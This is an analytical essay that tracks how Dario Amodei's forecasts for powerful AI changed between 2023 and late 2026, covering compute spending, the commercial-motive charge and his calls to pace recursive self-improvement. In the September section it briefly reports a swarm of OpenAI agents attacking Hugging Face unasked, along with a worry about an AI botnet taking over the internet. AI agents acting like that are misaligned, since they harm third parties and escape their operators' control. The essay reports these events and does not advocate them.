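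Patel thought the bigger obstacle was that models don't learn on the job. Amodei believed they might not need to. Training already gives a model far broader knowledge than any one person has, and the model can take in about a million tokens at a time, which he compared to days or weeks of human reading. He thought those two things "may just be enough" for the country of geniuses, though there might be gaps. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve learning on the job within a year or two. Patel suspected that people would then notice some other missing ability, as had happened before. Amodei replied that supposed barriers had tended to disappear as models grew.

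When pressed for a year, Amodei said he had "a strong view—99%, 95%" that all this would happen within ten years. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. A few minutes later he said he had very high conviction about "a few years", and that his forecast for the technology would not be off by much.

About half an hour earlier he had said 90%, which he described as about as certain as anyone could be. Going from 90% to 99% reduces the chance of being wrong from one in ten to one in a hundred, but he was talking off the cuff, so the figures are best read as rough. Amodei also told Patel that he did not believe AI was "basically at AGI", and that the country of geniuses very clearly did not exist yet.

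### Whether the figures fit together

A simple calculation can test whether the short-term hunch is compatible with the ten-year odds. It is only an illustration, and Amodei did not propose it. Suppose that powerful AI has the same chance of arriving in every year that begins without it. If m is the median wait in years, the chance that it has arrived after t years is

P(t) = 1 − 0.5^(t/m)

because the chance of still waiting halves every m years. With a median of three years, the chance of still waiting after ten is 0.5^(10/3), or about 10%, which leaves a 90% chance of arrival. With a median of two years, the chance of arrival by then is 97%. The table counts from 13 February 2026 and adds an 18-month wait and a five-year wait, the second of which is close to what Hassabis said in Davos.

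| Median wait | Chance in each year | Chance by the end of 2030 | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 years | 29% | 82% | 97% |
| 3 years | 21% | 68% | 90% |
| 5 years | 13% | 49% | 75% |

Amodei's short-term and ten-year forecasts are consistent by this test. His ten-year figures of 90% to 99% correspond to medians between 18 months and three years, which lie inside the range of his hunch.

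His words fit a median of three years less well. In the essay he gave powerful AI "a very strong chance" of arriving in the next few years, and a year earlier he had written that it would almost certainly come by 2030. That median implies only a 68% chance by the end of 2030, which most people would call likely rather than almost certain.

A constant yearly chance may be the wrong assumption, since Amodei described a technology on a steady course, with a few ways it could all go wrong. Suppose that, judged from the start, each of the next five years has an 18% chance of being the year powerful AI arrives, and the remaining 10% covers everything later. The chance of arrival then reaches 54% after three years and 90% after five. Those figures fit both the 50/50 hunch and the "very strong chance", and the last 10% corresponds to Taiwan and the unverifiable tasks.

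Even that doesn't fit everything he told Patel. Later in the interview he described the slowest case he found plausible for AI revenue, and in it the country of geniuses arrives in 2028. But if it has only an even chance of arriving within three years, it is about as likely as not to come after 2028, so he was treating the middle of his own distribution as the slow end. He may have believed in the one-to-two-year version of his hunch more than "50/50" suggests, or he may have stopped thinking about the technical uncertainty once the conversation turned to money.

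### The dispute over buying computing power

Patel doubted that Anthropic was buying computing power the way a company that believed these odds would. Amodei replied by working through the figures, because he feared that Anthropic would go bankrupt if customers were slow to pay.

Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years and stood at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. To serve that demand, Anthropic would have to commit well in advance to buying $1 trillion of computing a year. Amodei assumed a five-year commitment, which would total $5 trillion. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would be $250 billion a year at the end of 2027, and Anthropic's annual computing bill would be four times its revenue. If the tenfold growth ran a year late, the bill would be ten times its revenue.

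*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) compared this with other companies' spending. Anthropic had announced $50 billion of spending on American data centres the previous November. In 2026, Amazon planned to spend $200 billion, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. Those companies have large established businesses that could absorb a mistake. Amodei said Anthropic was nonetheless buying an amount comparable to what the biggest players in AI were buying, and accused unnamed competitors of not having worked out the risks on a spreadsheet.

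Amodei's own probabilities support his caution, and a board that fully shared his hunch could still refuse to buy a trillion dollars of computing for the end of 2027. The purchase pays off only if powerful AI exists by then and customers are already paying for it. If powerful AI has the same chance of arriving each year and the median wait is two or three years, the probability that it exists by then is between 35% and 48%. If there is then a 50% chance that customers start paying immediately, the purchase has about a one in five chance of paying off and otherwise ruins the company.

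Patel's better objection was that the geniuses would not need to wait for customers. If JPMorgan or Moderna did not want to hire them, they could start their own companies. Most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work, and the geniuses could invent drugs that did. Above all, they could do AI research for Anthropic. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing to run a real country of human geniuses, and wondered whether he and Amodei meant the same thing by "country of geniuses."

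Amodei gave two partial replies. He said clinical trials would go much faster than usual but still take time. He also questioned whether $1 trillion a year of computing would do much more for research than $300 billion, since a model's ability rises with the logarithm of what a company spends. In his DeepSeek essay, he had guessed that a tenfold increase in scale might take a model from undergraduate to PhD level. By that estimate, going from $300 billion to $1 trillion would bring about half that improvement. Patel replied that the difference would matter if a competitor was buying $1 trillion of computing, and that even diminishing returns on a genius could be quite high.

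On this point Patel was more persuasive. The logarithm describes the gains from training a bigger model, not from running three times as many copies of a model that is already brilliant, and Amodei emphasizes those millions of copies in his definition. If tripling the number of geniuses adds little, they are worth less than their name suggests, but if it adds a lot, caution about customers is a weaker reason not to buy.

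Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), accepted most of the bankruptcy argument but noted that buying computing power too early would ruin the company only if it couldn't resell that power at the same price or better. He is right, but resale would help most if Anthropic alone had fallen behind. If powerful AI came late for everybody, every laboratory would have spare chips to sell at the same time, and the price would collapse.

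Mowshowitz also pointed out that Anthropic might not have been able to make the bet. So much computing was not obviously for sale, the company's credit would not have covered it, and its investors might have objected. Amodei had said something similar about a larger sum, telling Patel that $10 trillion of computing for mid-2027 could not be produced. So the size of Anthropic's orders may reflect what it could get as much as what it believed. Mowshowitz still thought Amodei was both overconfident and "more confident than his business decisions reflect".

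When Patel said that even a three-year wait called for building far more, Amodei switched from discussing Anthropic to discussing the whole industry. He estimated that companies were building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that the figure was roughly tripling every year, which would make it about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, that capacity would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. In his view, the industry was therefore building for the world he predicted. But he was extrapolating in his head, and companies had not signed contracts for most of that capacity.

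Near the end of this exchange, Patel suggested that Amodei's position was compatible with AI being ten years away from generating trillions of dollars. Amodei rejected this, saying he found it hard to see how there would not be trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. In his slow case, revenue is in the low hundreds of billions when the country of geniuses arrives in 2028, and takes two more years to reach the trillions. Unlike a claim about genius, this forecast can be checked against company accounts. If it failed, though, the accounts would not show whether the technology had arrived late or customers had been slow to adopt it.

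### What he added in India

Amodei had given Patel odds and years, but he gave Indian audiences neither. In his conversation with Matthan and Nilekani on the day of the speech, he attached no date to powerful AI. He also gave no years for the economic growth rates he floated there, which Outlook Business reported in *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026).

During the same visit he recorded a long interview in Bengaluru with Nikhil Kamath, a co-founder of the Indian stockbroker Zerodha. The Singju Post (2026) published a transcript on 24 February. Amodei said it surprised him that models were "so close" to the level of human intelligence and that society had not noticed. He compared AI to a tsunami already visible on the horizon, which people explain away as a trick of the light. The comparison conveys urgency but indicates little about when he expected powerful AI to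 arrive. *'AI Tsunami' Is Coming; World Dangerously Underprepared* (2026), a news agency report in The Free Press Journal, changed "so close" to AI reaching human-level capabilities "much faster" than most people realise, which describes the speed of progress rather than how close models already are.

He was more cautious about physical work with Kamath than with Patel. He had told Patel that robotics might "tack on another year or two" after the country of geniuses, but he told Kamath only that it would happen "at some point", as something distinct from current progress in AI. He thought it possible, "maybe even likely", that AI would in the long run be better than people at basically everything, including robotics and the human touch. He said this went beyond the country of geniuses, which is purely virtual.

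In the same answer he asked whether AI would be "better than us at basically everything", then immediately whether it would be "better than most humans". He evidently saw little difference between the two. This makes it more likely that "most humans" was also casual phrasing in New Delhi rather than a deliberately lower threshold.

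## How far the date and the wording moved

The table lists Amodei's main forecasts up to New Delhi and one that Anthropic made in its own name. Where he gave a number of years, the window is counted from the date of the statement.

| Statement | Threshold | Window | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, US Senate | Supplying every missing step towards a biological weapon | July 2025 to July 2026 | "a substantial risk", without safeguards |
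| August 2023, first Patel interview | An hour's conversation like a well-educated person's | August 2025 to August 2026 | "could" |
| October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest | "could", or might take "much longer" |
| November 2024, Fridman interview | Powerful AI | 2026 or 2027, probably with a "mild delay" | "not at all confident" |
| January 2025, Davos | Better than almost all humans at almost everything | January 2027 to January 2028, or somewhat later | "relatively confident" |
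| January 2025, DeepSeek essay | Smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | "most likely" |
| February 2025, Paris | Country of geniuses | 2026 or 2027, and 2030 at the latest | "possibly", then "almost certainly" |
| March 2025, Anthropic's website | Matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "we expect" |
| March 2025, Council on Foreign Relations | Matching Nobel Prize winners | March 2027 to March 2029 | 70% or 80% |
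| April 2025, interpretability essay | Country of geniuses | 2026 or 2027 at the earliest | "could" |
| January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Powerful AI | January 2027 to January 2028, or the next few years | "a decent chance", then "a very strong chance" |
| 13 February 2026, second Patel interview | Country of geniuses | February 2027 to February 2028, maybe 2029; within ten years | 50/50; at least 90% |
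| 19 February 2026, New Delhi | Better than most humans at most things | "a small number of years" | No figure and no hedge |

### Measuring the slip

A forecast slips when the date it points to moves later. Suppose a forecaster says at time t₀ that powerful AI is w₀ away, and at a later time t₁ that it is w₁ away. The slip is then

(t₁ + w₁) − (t₀ + w₀)

In Davos on 21 January 2025, Amodei himself chose two or three years as the interval for his forecast. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) quotes him as "relatively confident" that models would "gradually get better than us at almost everything" in that time. The middle of that window is July 2027. By 13 February 2026, when Patel published his second interview with Amodei, Amodei's hunch was one to two years, "maybe more like one to three". The midpoints of those ranges are August 2027 and February 2028, so the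 forecast had slipped by one to seven months over thirteen months.

Other starting points give quite different answers.

| Earlier forecast | Middle of its window | Change by February 2026 | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davos, January 2025 | July 2027 | 1 to 7 months later | 13 months |
| DeepSeek essay, January 2025 | Start of 2027 | 7 to 13 months later | 12 months |
| Anthropic's website, March 2025 | Start of 2027 | 7 to 13 months later | 11 months |
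| Council on Foreign Relations, March 2025 | March 2028 | 1 to 7 months earlier | 11 months |

So the forecast Amodei gave Patel can look nearly on time, about a year late or slightly early. He spoke in Davos and published the DeepSeek essay in the same month, yet the midpoints of the two forecast windows are more than six months apart. He probably had roughly two or three years in mind and worded it differently each time, rather than changing his mind that much in a few days. If so, a six-month gap between any two of his statements means very little.

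Anthropic's forecast gives one of the largest slips in date, but it is an unreliable baseline. Anthropic wrote on its website that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and credited this to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had written only "could". The web page also overstates the document it summarises, Anthropic's (2025) submission to the White House on 6 March. In the submission, the company anticipated that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which is an earliest date. The shortest wait Amodei gave Patel, one year, ends in February 2027, which is still within the submission's range.

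But the same submission contains a much firmer sentence: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." The term ends in January 2029. Redwood Research guessed that this sentence implied a probability of about 80%. If Amodei's hunch in February 2026 was even odds on powerful AI within one to three years, he gave it only about a 50% chance of arriving by nearly the same date.

The Council on Foreign Relations forecast raises the same difficulty. Amodei was 70% or 80% confident in a window that closed in March 2029, so he seemed to put the chance of powerful AI by then at about three in four. Eleven months later, in New Delhi, his window had an earlier midpoint but he gave it lower odds. If he meant even odds on one to two years, the two forecasts are roughly consistent, because the probability could still rise to three in four during the third year. If he meant even odds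 on one to three years, he had become less confident despite the earlier midpoint.

Amodei's predicted date for powerful AI probably moved later by a few months, and perhaps by as much as a year. His wording is too loose to measure the change more precisely.

### The charge that the date keeps receding

Axios argued in February 2025, in an article about Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, that "Coming in just a few years" is a convenient forecast for the AI industry. In its view, the forecast is close enough to excite people but far enough off that most will have forgotten it when it falls due, so the companies can make it again. In *Hype, Anthropic’s Dario Amodei, the podcasters who love him*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused Amodei in particular of quietly moving his dates back, and suggested that he had learned the tactic from Elon Musk.

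If powerful AI were always the same distance away, the forecast date would slip by a month for every month that passed. It slipped by 0.1 to 0.5 months per month from the Davos interview to Patel's, and by 0.6 to 1.2 from the DeepSeek essay or Anthropic's website to Patel's interview. The charge that powerful AI is always equally far off therefore holds only with the earliest of the 2025 dates and the longer version of Amodei's hunch.

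In August 2023, Amodei told Patel that a model able to talk for an hour like a generally well-educated person "could happen in two or three years". Marcus took this as a forecast of AGI. The middle of that window was February 2026, when Patel interviewed Amodei again, so on Marcus's reading the date had slipped by 18 to 24 months by then. Cody Fenwick, replying to a similar charge in an online discussion in 2025, compared the 2023 forecast with the Paris statement about a country of geniuses to show that Amodei had not simply postponed a single forecast.

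Fenwick was right about the threshold, though Marcus's mistake was easy to make, because Patel had asked about AI that was "kind of human level". Marcus had a better complaint about journalists, pointing out that the hosts of the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* never mentioned Amodei's 2023 forecast when they interviewed him in 2025.

A forecaster can honestly predict the same wait year after year. Someone who thinks powerful AI has the same chance of arriving in every year, as in the earlier calculation testing Amodei's odds, has no reason to expect a shorter wait after a year passes without it.

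Amodei can't use that defence, because he gets his dates by extending a curve. In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that if something doubles every six months, it looks only one-sixteenth of the way there two years before it arrives, and a quarter of the way there one year before. So if progress stays on the curve for a year, a two-year wait has to fall to one year.

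If a forecaster who uses this method says "two years" and says it again a year later, something in the calculation must have changed, and the change would deserve an explanation. Ability may not have grown, in which case it is still at a sixteenth of the target. The forecaster may have quadrupled the target. Or ability may have reached a quarter of the target as predicted but now be doubling only once a year, so the last two doublings will take two years.

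Amodei told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". If so, the 30 months he had in mind in Davos should have shrunk to about 17 by February 2026, but in New Delhi he gave 18 to 24. The wait got shorter, as his method requires, but by only six to twelve months over the thirteen months between the two forecasts.

Uncertainty about the target could explain why the wait didn't shrink by the full thirteen months. A forecaster might be sure how fast AI will progress but think powerful AI is equally likely to be one, two, three or four years away, an average wait of two and a half years. If a year passes without powerful AI, the remaining possibilities are one, two and three years away, so the average wait is two years. It has fallen by only six months, even though progress was exactly on trend. But this doesn't excuse much of Amodei's slip. He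 had said two or three years, so he should have learned little from the absence of powerful AI after only thirteen months.

Amodei also has to choose which trend to extend. In late 2025, Redwood Research extended the trend in METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, and projected that by the end of 2026 they would manage 16-hour tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. It also worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 and concluded that AI would need to do virtually all of a laboratory's research engineering by December 2026. It thought the trend fell far short of that and put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Anthropic's date required progress to speed up sharply. METR studied the company and found that progress did speed up in 2026, so the trend Redwood Research used is no longer reliable either.

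Redwood Research also answered the complaint that such forecasts can never fail, by setting a test. It would count Anthropic's forecast as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously could do none of three things:

- carry on AI research without human help, at least as fast as people would
- do virtually all the remote scientific work of almost any one company or laboratory, in most relevant fields
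- do the great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely.

Anthropic could fail this test while Amodei's February 2026 forecast remained open, because the longer version of his hunch runs to February 2029.

### Ranking the thresholds

Amodei's general thresholds, from easiest to hardest, are roughly these:

1. holding an hour's conversation like a well-educated person (August 2023)
2. outdoing most humans at most things (New Delhi)
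3. outdoing almost all humans at almost everything (January 2025)
4. matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines (Anthropic, March 2025)
5. powerful AI as he defined it in October 2024.

The Senate forecast doesn't belong in this list because it concerned a single dangerous skill. The order is debatable in places. The January 2025 threshold, "almost everything", could include plumbing and nursing, which powerful AI doesn't have to do, so in that respect it is the hardest to meet.

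Anthropic's version of the definition is easier to meet than Amodei's. The summary on the company's website lists four properties, while Amodei listed six. It omits the millions of copies working at many times human speed. It also omits writing from the list of disciplines, so the model no longer has to produce extremely good novels. Anthropic's firmest date was therefore for a slightly lower level of ability, which may explain some of the apparent slip between that date and what Amodei told Patel.

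The gap between outdoing most humans and outdoing Nobel Prize winners is far larger, as a task in biology shows. In the 2000s, biologists worked out that many bacteria defend themselves with CRISPR, a system that stores fragments of DNA from viruses and uses them to recognise and cut up the same viruses when they return. Suppose a model knows only what biologists knew in 2010, and someone asks it to choose a research project and carry it out using a laboratory's equipment.

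A model might propose to survey more species of bacteria for the same defence, plan the work properly and interpret the results correctly, and a journal might well publish its paper. Most adults couldn't begin this task, so the model would have outdone almost all humans at it, while the New Delhi threshold requires it to outdo only most humans.

Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won a Nobel Prize for showing that scientists could direct a bacterial enzyme that cuts DNA to a chosen stretch of it, which made the enzyme a tool for editing genes. A model that never had an idea of that kind would fall short of a Nobel Prize winner, however many sound surveys it completed. Amodei gave Patel their discovery, CRISPR gene editing, as an example of the work he was least sure AI would learn to do.

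The time between the New Delhi threshold and the Nobel one could be substantial. Redwood Research observed that AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals at something to beating all of them. In biology, the distance between the two thresholds is even greater, because most humans are well below a decent professional.

If "a small number of years" meant one to three, Amodei meant "most humans" literally, and models need one more year to get from that level to the Nobel level, powerful AI would arrive between February 2028 and February 2030. The middle of that range is 19 months later than the middle of the Davos window, although only thirteen months passed between the two forecasts.

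### Why the New Delhi wording was softer

If Amodei meant the New Delhi forecast literally, he had become much less optimistic since speaking to Patel, whose interview had come out six days earlier. Patel may have recorded it somewhat earlier, but it can't have been by much, because Amodei mentioned Anthropic's revenue for January. He gave no public sign of having changed his mind. During the same trip to India, he told Kamath that models were "so close" to human intelligence, according to The Singju Post's transcript.

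In late January, Fortune called Amodei's essay on AI's risks perhaps his most explicit prediction yet, and reported that he wrote that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years". This overstated his claim, since he had expressly denied that powerful AI was "definitely coming" in one to two years. Still, readers who accepted Fortune's account would not have thought he was retreating from his earlier predictions.

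Amodei had told Patel that he was very confident of "a few years" but had only a hunch about one or two. In New Delhi he seems to have given the forecast he was confident in and left out the hunch. That would explain both the vague window and the flat tone, because a forecaster can be more certain when he allows more time.

Another explanation is the occasion, a five-minute speech at an event hosted by India's prime minister. In his longer conversation there that day, Amodei emphasised what AI could do for poorer countries, where he thought the benefits would be most pronounced, Outlook Business reported.

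Anthropic wrote the Paris statement of February 2025 for a summit in the same series. It is shorter than the New Delhi speech but still gives 2026, 2027 and a final date of 2030, so lack of time can't be the whole reason Amodei named no year in India. Courtesy may have mattered more, since he was thanking his host in person in New Delhi, whereas he issued the Paris statement in writing and used it to criticise the summit. But he still raised unwelcome subjects in New Delhi. In CNBC-TV18's transcript he warns of misuse by governments, of AI acting on its own and of "a time of disruption" for the economy, so courtesy need not have stopped him from naming a year.

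The occasion explains the missing year better than it explains the lower threshold, which looks like a loose paraphrase. Less than a month earlier, Amodei had reprinted his full definition of powerful AI, including the reference to Nobel Prize winners, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In New Delhi he referred back to it as "what I've called a country of geniuses", which would have been odd if he had wanted to lower the standard.

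His next remarks support the same reading. According to CNBC-TV18's transcript, he described "that level of capability" as something the world had never seen, with the potential to end diseases "incurable for thousands of years" and free billions of people from poverty. A system that was only better at biology than most humans could not do these things, since most humans can't do biology at all. In 2024, he had expected the same benefits from powerful AI.

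Amodei's wording was just as loose in the DeepSeek essay, and again in his conversation with Kamath. The two uses of "most" in the speech don't support a strong conclusion, especially since reporters punctuated the speech differently.

Amodei most likely left out the years to suit a short ceremonial speech and said "most humans" out of habit. There is the least evidence for the explanation that he really retreated from his forecast in those six days. His forecast had already slipped by a few months before he reached India, and he had partly acknowledged this in Davos that January, when he said that his forecast of 2026 or 2027 would not be "that far off".

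### The charge of commercial motive

Some critics think the dates are meant to raise money. When *Machines of Loving Grace* appeared in October 2024, The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that the timing might not be a coincidence, since Anthropic was looking for new investors. Marcus wrote that a sceptic might ask whether Amodei was trying to drive up the company's valuation "by always hinting AGI being 2-3 years away". He also noted that Anthropic was advertising many jobs for programmers while Amodei forecast that AI would soon write nearly all code. This point is weak, because the forecast was about lines of code and Amodei expected programmers to have other work for a while.

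Amodei has an incentive to predict an early date, because investors will pay more for a company that may own a "country of geniuses" in two years than for one that may own it in twenty. This could bias his forecasts even if he is sincere. An executive who spends his days persuading investors, recruits and customers that AI is about to change everything could easily come to believe an early date on weaker evidence than he would otherwise accept.

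When Kamath suggested that Anthropic's concern for the greater good was a pose, Amodei replied that "Warning about risks is not in our commercial interest", according to The Singju Post. He asked people to judge the company by its actions. He said that in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic had held back an early version of Claude for fear of starting a race, and he thought it had probably lost the lead in consumer AI as a result. He added that the company had supported regulation that other AI companies opposed, and that its position on chip exports had angered its own suppliers.

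Those decisions are decent evidence that Amodei means what he says about danger, but weaker evidence that he means what he says about dates. Investors may welcome a warning that AI will soon be capable enough to be dangerous, even if it alarms legislators, because it implies that AI will soon be worth a great deal of money.

His interview with Kantrowitz offers better evidence that he is sincere about timing. In The Singju Post's transcript, he puts the chance that models stop improving at some point in the next two years at "maybe 20 or 25%", and says that everyone would then make fun of him. A chief executive who cared only about the valuation would have little reason to volunteer that figure. He also said his pitch to investors had been that Anthropic could do for $100 million what others needed $1 billion to do. That pitch doesn't depend on a date, though efficiency is worth more if the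 returns are large and will come soon.

The essay that The Decoder found suspicious contains one of the most cautiously worded forecasts, but it ought to contain one of the boldest if fundraising were driving the dates.

The charge fits Anthropic's communications in March 2025 better. In a website summary of its requests to the White House, the company changed Amodei's "could" to "we expect". The requests included 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and a government-wide search for work that AI could help with. Both would benefit a company that sells AI, and both seem more urgent if powerful AI is less than two years away. Anthropic also asked the government to test American models for security risks, which a company that wanted only to sell more of them would be unlikely to request. Whoever wrote the summary may simply have been careless. Either way, policymakers and journalists who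 read only the summary saw a much firmer forecast than the one Amodei had published.

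## March to December 2026: later statements and what AI can now do

After New Delhi, Amodei went back to giving a number of years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), an essay from June, he wrote that powerful AI was likely if AI's scaling laws continued for "only a year or two longer". By September he believed progress had sped up sharply, and he wanted the whole industry to slow down.

### June: a year or two more of scaling

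The June forecast gives a window from June 2027 to June 2028. In January Amodei had given powerful AI "a decent chance" of arriving in one to two years, so the window moved about five months later. On dates alone, this fits his critics' complaint that his forecast keeps receding. But he sounded more confident in June, because "likely" is stronger than "a decent chance".

The word "likely" applies only if scaling continues. If powerful AI can't arrive without it, the overall chance is

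P(powerful AI) = P(scaling continues) × P(powerful AI, if scaling continues)

In July 2025 Amodei put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at 20 or 25%, which leaves a 75 to 80% chance that they keep improving. If he still thought so, and "likely" means 70 to 80%, the overall chance is between 0.75 × 0.7 and 0.8 × 0.8, or 53% to 64%. That is close to the even odds he gave Patel in February. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows how a firmer-sounding statement can express much the same belief.

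The scaling laws are also a strange condition for a dated forecast. Amodei wrote that they predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" and linked to the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, but the law in that paper describes a model's error in predicting text, not its cognitive ability. He probably meant only that progress would continue as before.

He gave a more concrete indication of progress in an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, apparently recorded at the end of April and released in June. Asked how far off self-improving AI was, he put the productivity gain from AI at 20–30%, up from 10–15% a year earlier, according to the summary of figures that accompanies the transcript of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). In February he had told Patel 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. The current figures he gave in the two interviews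 fit a rising trend, but the earlier figures he recalled are inconsistent, because a gain of 10–15% in spring 2025 would have had to shrink to 5% by that August. He was evidently estimating from memory.

Amodei also told Chang that Anthropic's revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate it would grow about 80-fold in a year, though he did not expect the pace to last. The company had planned for tenfold growth. In February he had feared that overestimating demand would bankrupt the company, but a few months later he had underestimated it. One quarter of growth is too little to show how fast AI will spread through the economy, but it is evidence against the longer delays he had allowed for.

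### September: "drastically faster"

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that since roughly that summer AI had been "advancing drastically faster", mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He did not give a new date for powerful AI, although a forecaster who gets his dates by extending a trend should bring them forward when the trend steepens. The essay does give two other time intervals, but both are hard to compare with his earlier forecasts.

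The first is about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that "in 6–12 months", or between March and September 2027, a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Like his 2023 warning to the Senate, this one is about a single dangerous skill. He worded it as a worry about what could happen.

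Fortune combined that weekend's two warnings in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026), under a headline that attributes to both men the view that something terrifying could happen in a matter of months. Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, told NBC that he expected AI's capabilities to be "quite scary" in "the next six months to a year". He was stating an expectation about AI in general, while Amodei was warning about botnets. Ma's article attributes each quotation correctly, but someone who read only the headline could think Amodei had made a much broader forecast than he did.

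The second interval is in the opening paragraph, where Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". In *Machines of Loving Grace* he had counted five to ten years of compressed biological progress from the arrival of powerful AI. Counting from September 2026 gives 2031 to 2036, which fits the 2024 timetable only if powerful AI was arriving at about that time. He can't have meant that it was, because later in the essay he discussed what to do with extra time "before models reach critical levels of capability". The phrase looks like another loose paraphrase of his earlier work, which in this case made the forecast more optimistic.

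That same weekend CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign"* (2026) promoted an interview in which Amodei said, as the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı translated it, that he didn't think he had been able to grasp fully what such fast progress would be like. In the title of the promotional video, he says that he didn't appreciate how fast AI would progress, which sounds more like an admission that his dates had been too late.

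Someone can predict a date correctly and still be unprepared for the experience. Amodei had told Chang much the same in the spring about Anthropic's rise. He was "not surprised", because the line on the graph was smooth, but living through it brought far more "detail and color". He had also spent two years naming 2026 and 2027, which makes the milder reading more plausible.

His account of the trend changed between the two interviews. In the spring he described a "smooth exponential". If progress became drastically faster in the summer, it rose above that curve. He had allowed for such a speed-up in January, when he gave AI's help in building its successors as his second reason for expecting powerful AI soon. But he had expected that help to compound gradually.

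### When the forecaster wants to slow down

In his January forecast in Davos, Amodei had assumed that nobody would deliberately slow down. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that by early June Anthropic was asking AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their successors. In September Amodei called for a slower pace immediately. He thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make AI safer.

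He turned this into specific proposals on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself would wait 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company had also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety work by then.

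These steps make the forecast harder to score, because observers will see only the actual arrival date of powerful AI, which includes any delay from a slowdown. Suppose it arrives in June 2029. If governments and companies had slowed progress by 18 months, it would otherwise have arrived in December 2027, the middle of Amodei's June window. If they had done nothing, it would have arrived a year after that window ended. A scorer therefore needs to estimate how AI would have developed without a slowdown, and people will disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about the forecast.

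The next day, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model of AI progress to estimate D for the steps that Anthropic has taken. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he estimated that a 14-day wait, if it stayed in force throughout the acceleration, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The six-week postponement of one training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime and the later run benefits from it. He thought this figure was slightly too low.

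A 60-to-90-day wait would have a larger effect. Lifland's median estimates are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work, assuming the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. All these figures are the middles of wide ranges.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposed that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of self-improvement from the most dangerous level of capability, which would make the total wait 84 days. The actual delay would probably be shorter, since the previous model can go on doing research while the new one sits idle.

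So if powerful AI arrives late, Anthropic's own measures can explain about a month of the delay. A slowdown big enough to explain a year or more would need laws or agreements, which everyone could see. Delays in between would be harder to judge, for example if several companies each held a model back for a few months and gave different reasons.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, can also make powerful AI arrive sooner. He conceded in the November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety draws its rivals into racing towards superintelligence as well. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, it may be partly because Anthropic spent the preceding years building it. This doesn't make the forecast any less accurate, but it means Amodei is predicting something he can influence.

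Amodei's call to slow down also weakens the charge of commercial motive, since a chief executive who only wanted to raise his company's value would be unlikely to ask for limits on its main product. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but points out that he was "not worried enough to delay going public", and that rules modelled on Anthropic's existing practices would suit the company that was already winning. Both observations are fair, but they count against Amodei's policies more than against his dates, because a leader who wanted to lock in an advantage would have reason to do so whether powerful AI was two years away or ten.

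### Is AI building its successor?

In January Amodei wrote that the current generation of AI might be one to two years from building the next one autonomously. That means between January 2027 and January 2028, so the forecast isn't due yet. In the November essay, as Lifland quotes it, he wrote that AI "isn't yet capable" of what he called full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human intervention or understanding. He thought it might be capable of this "in the near future".

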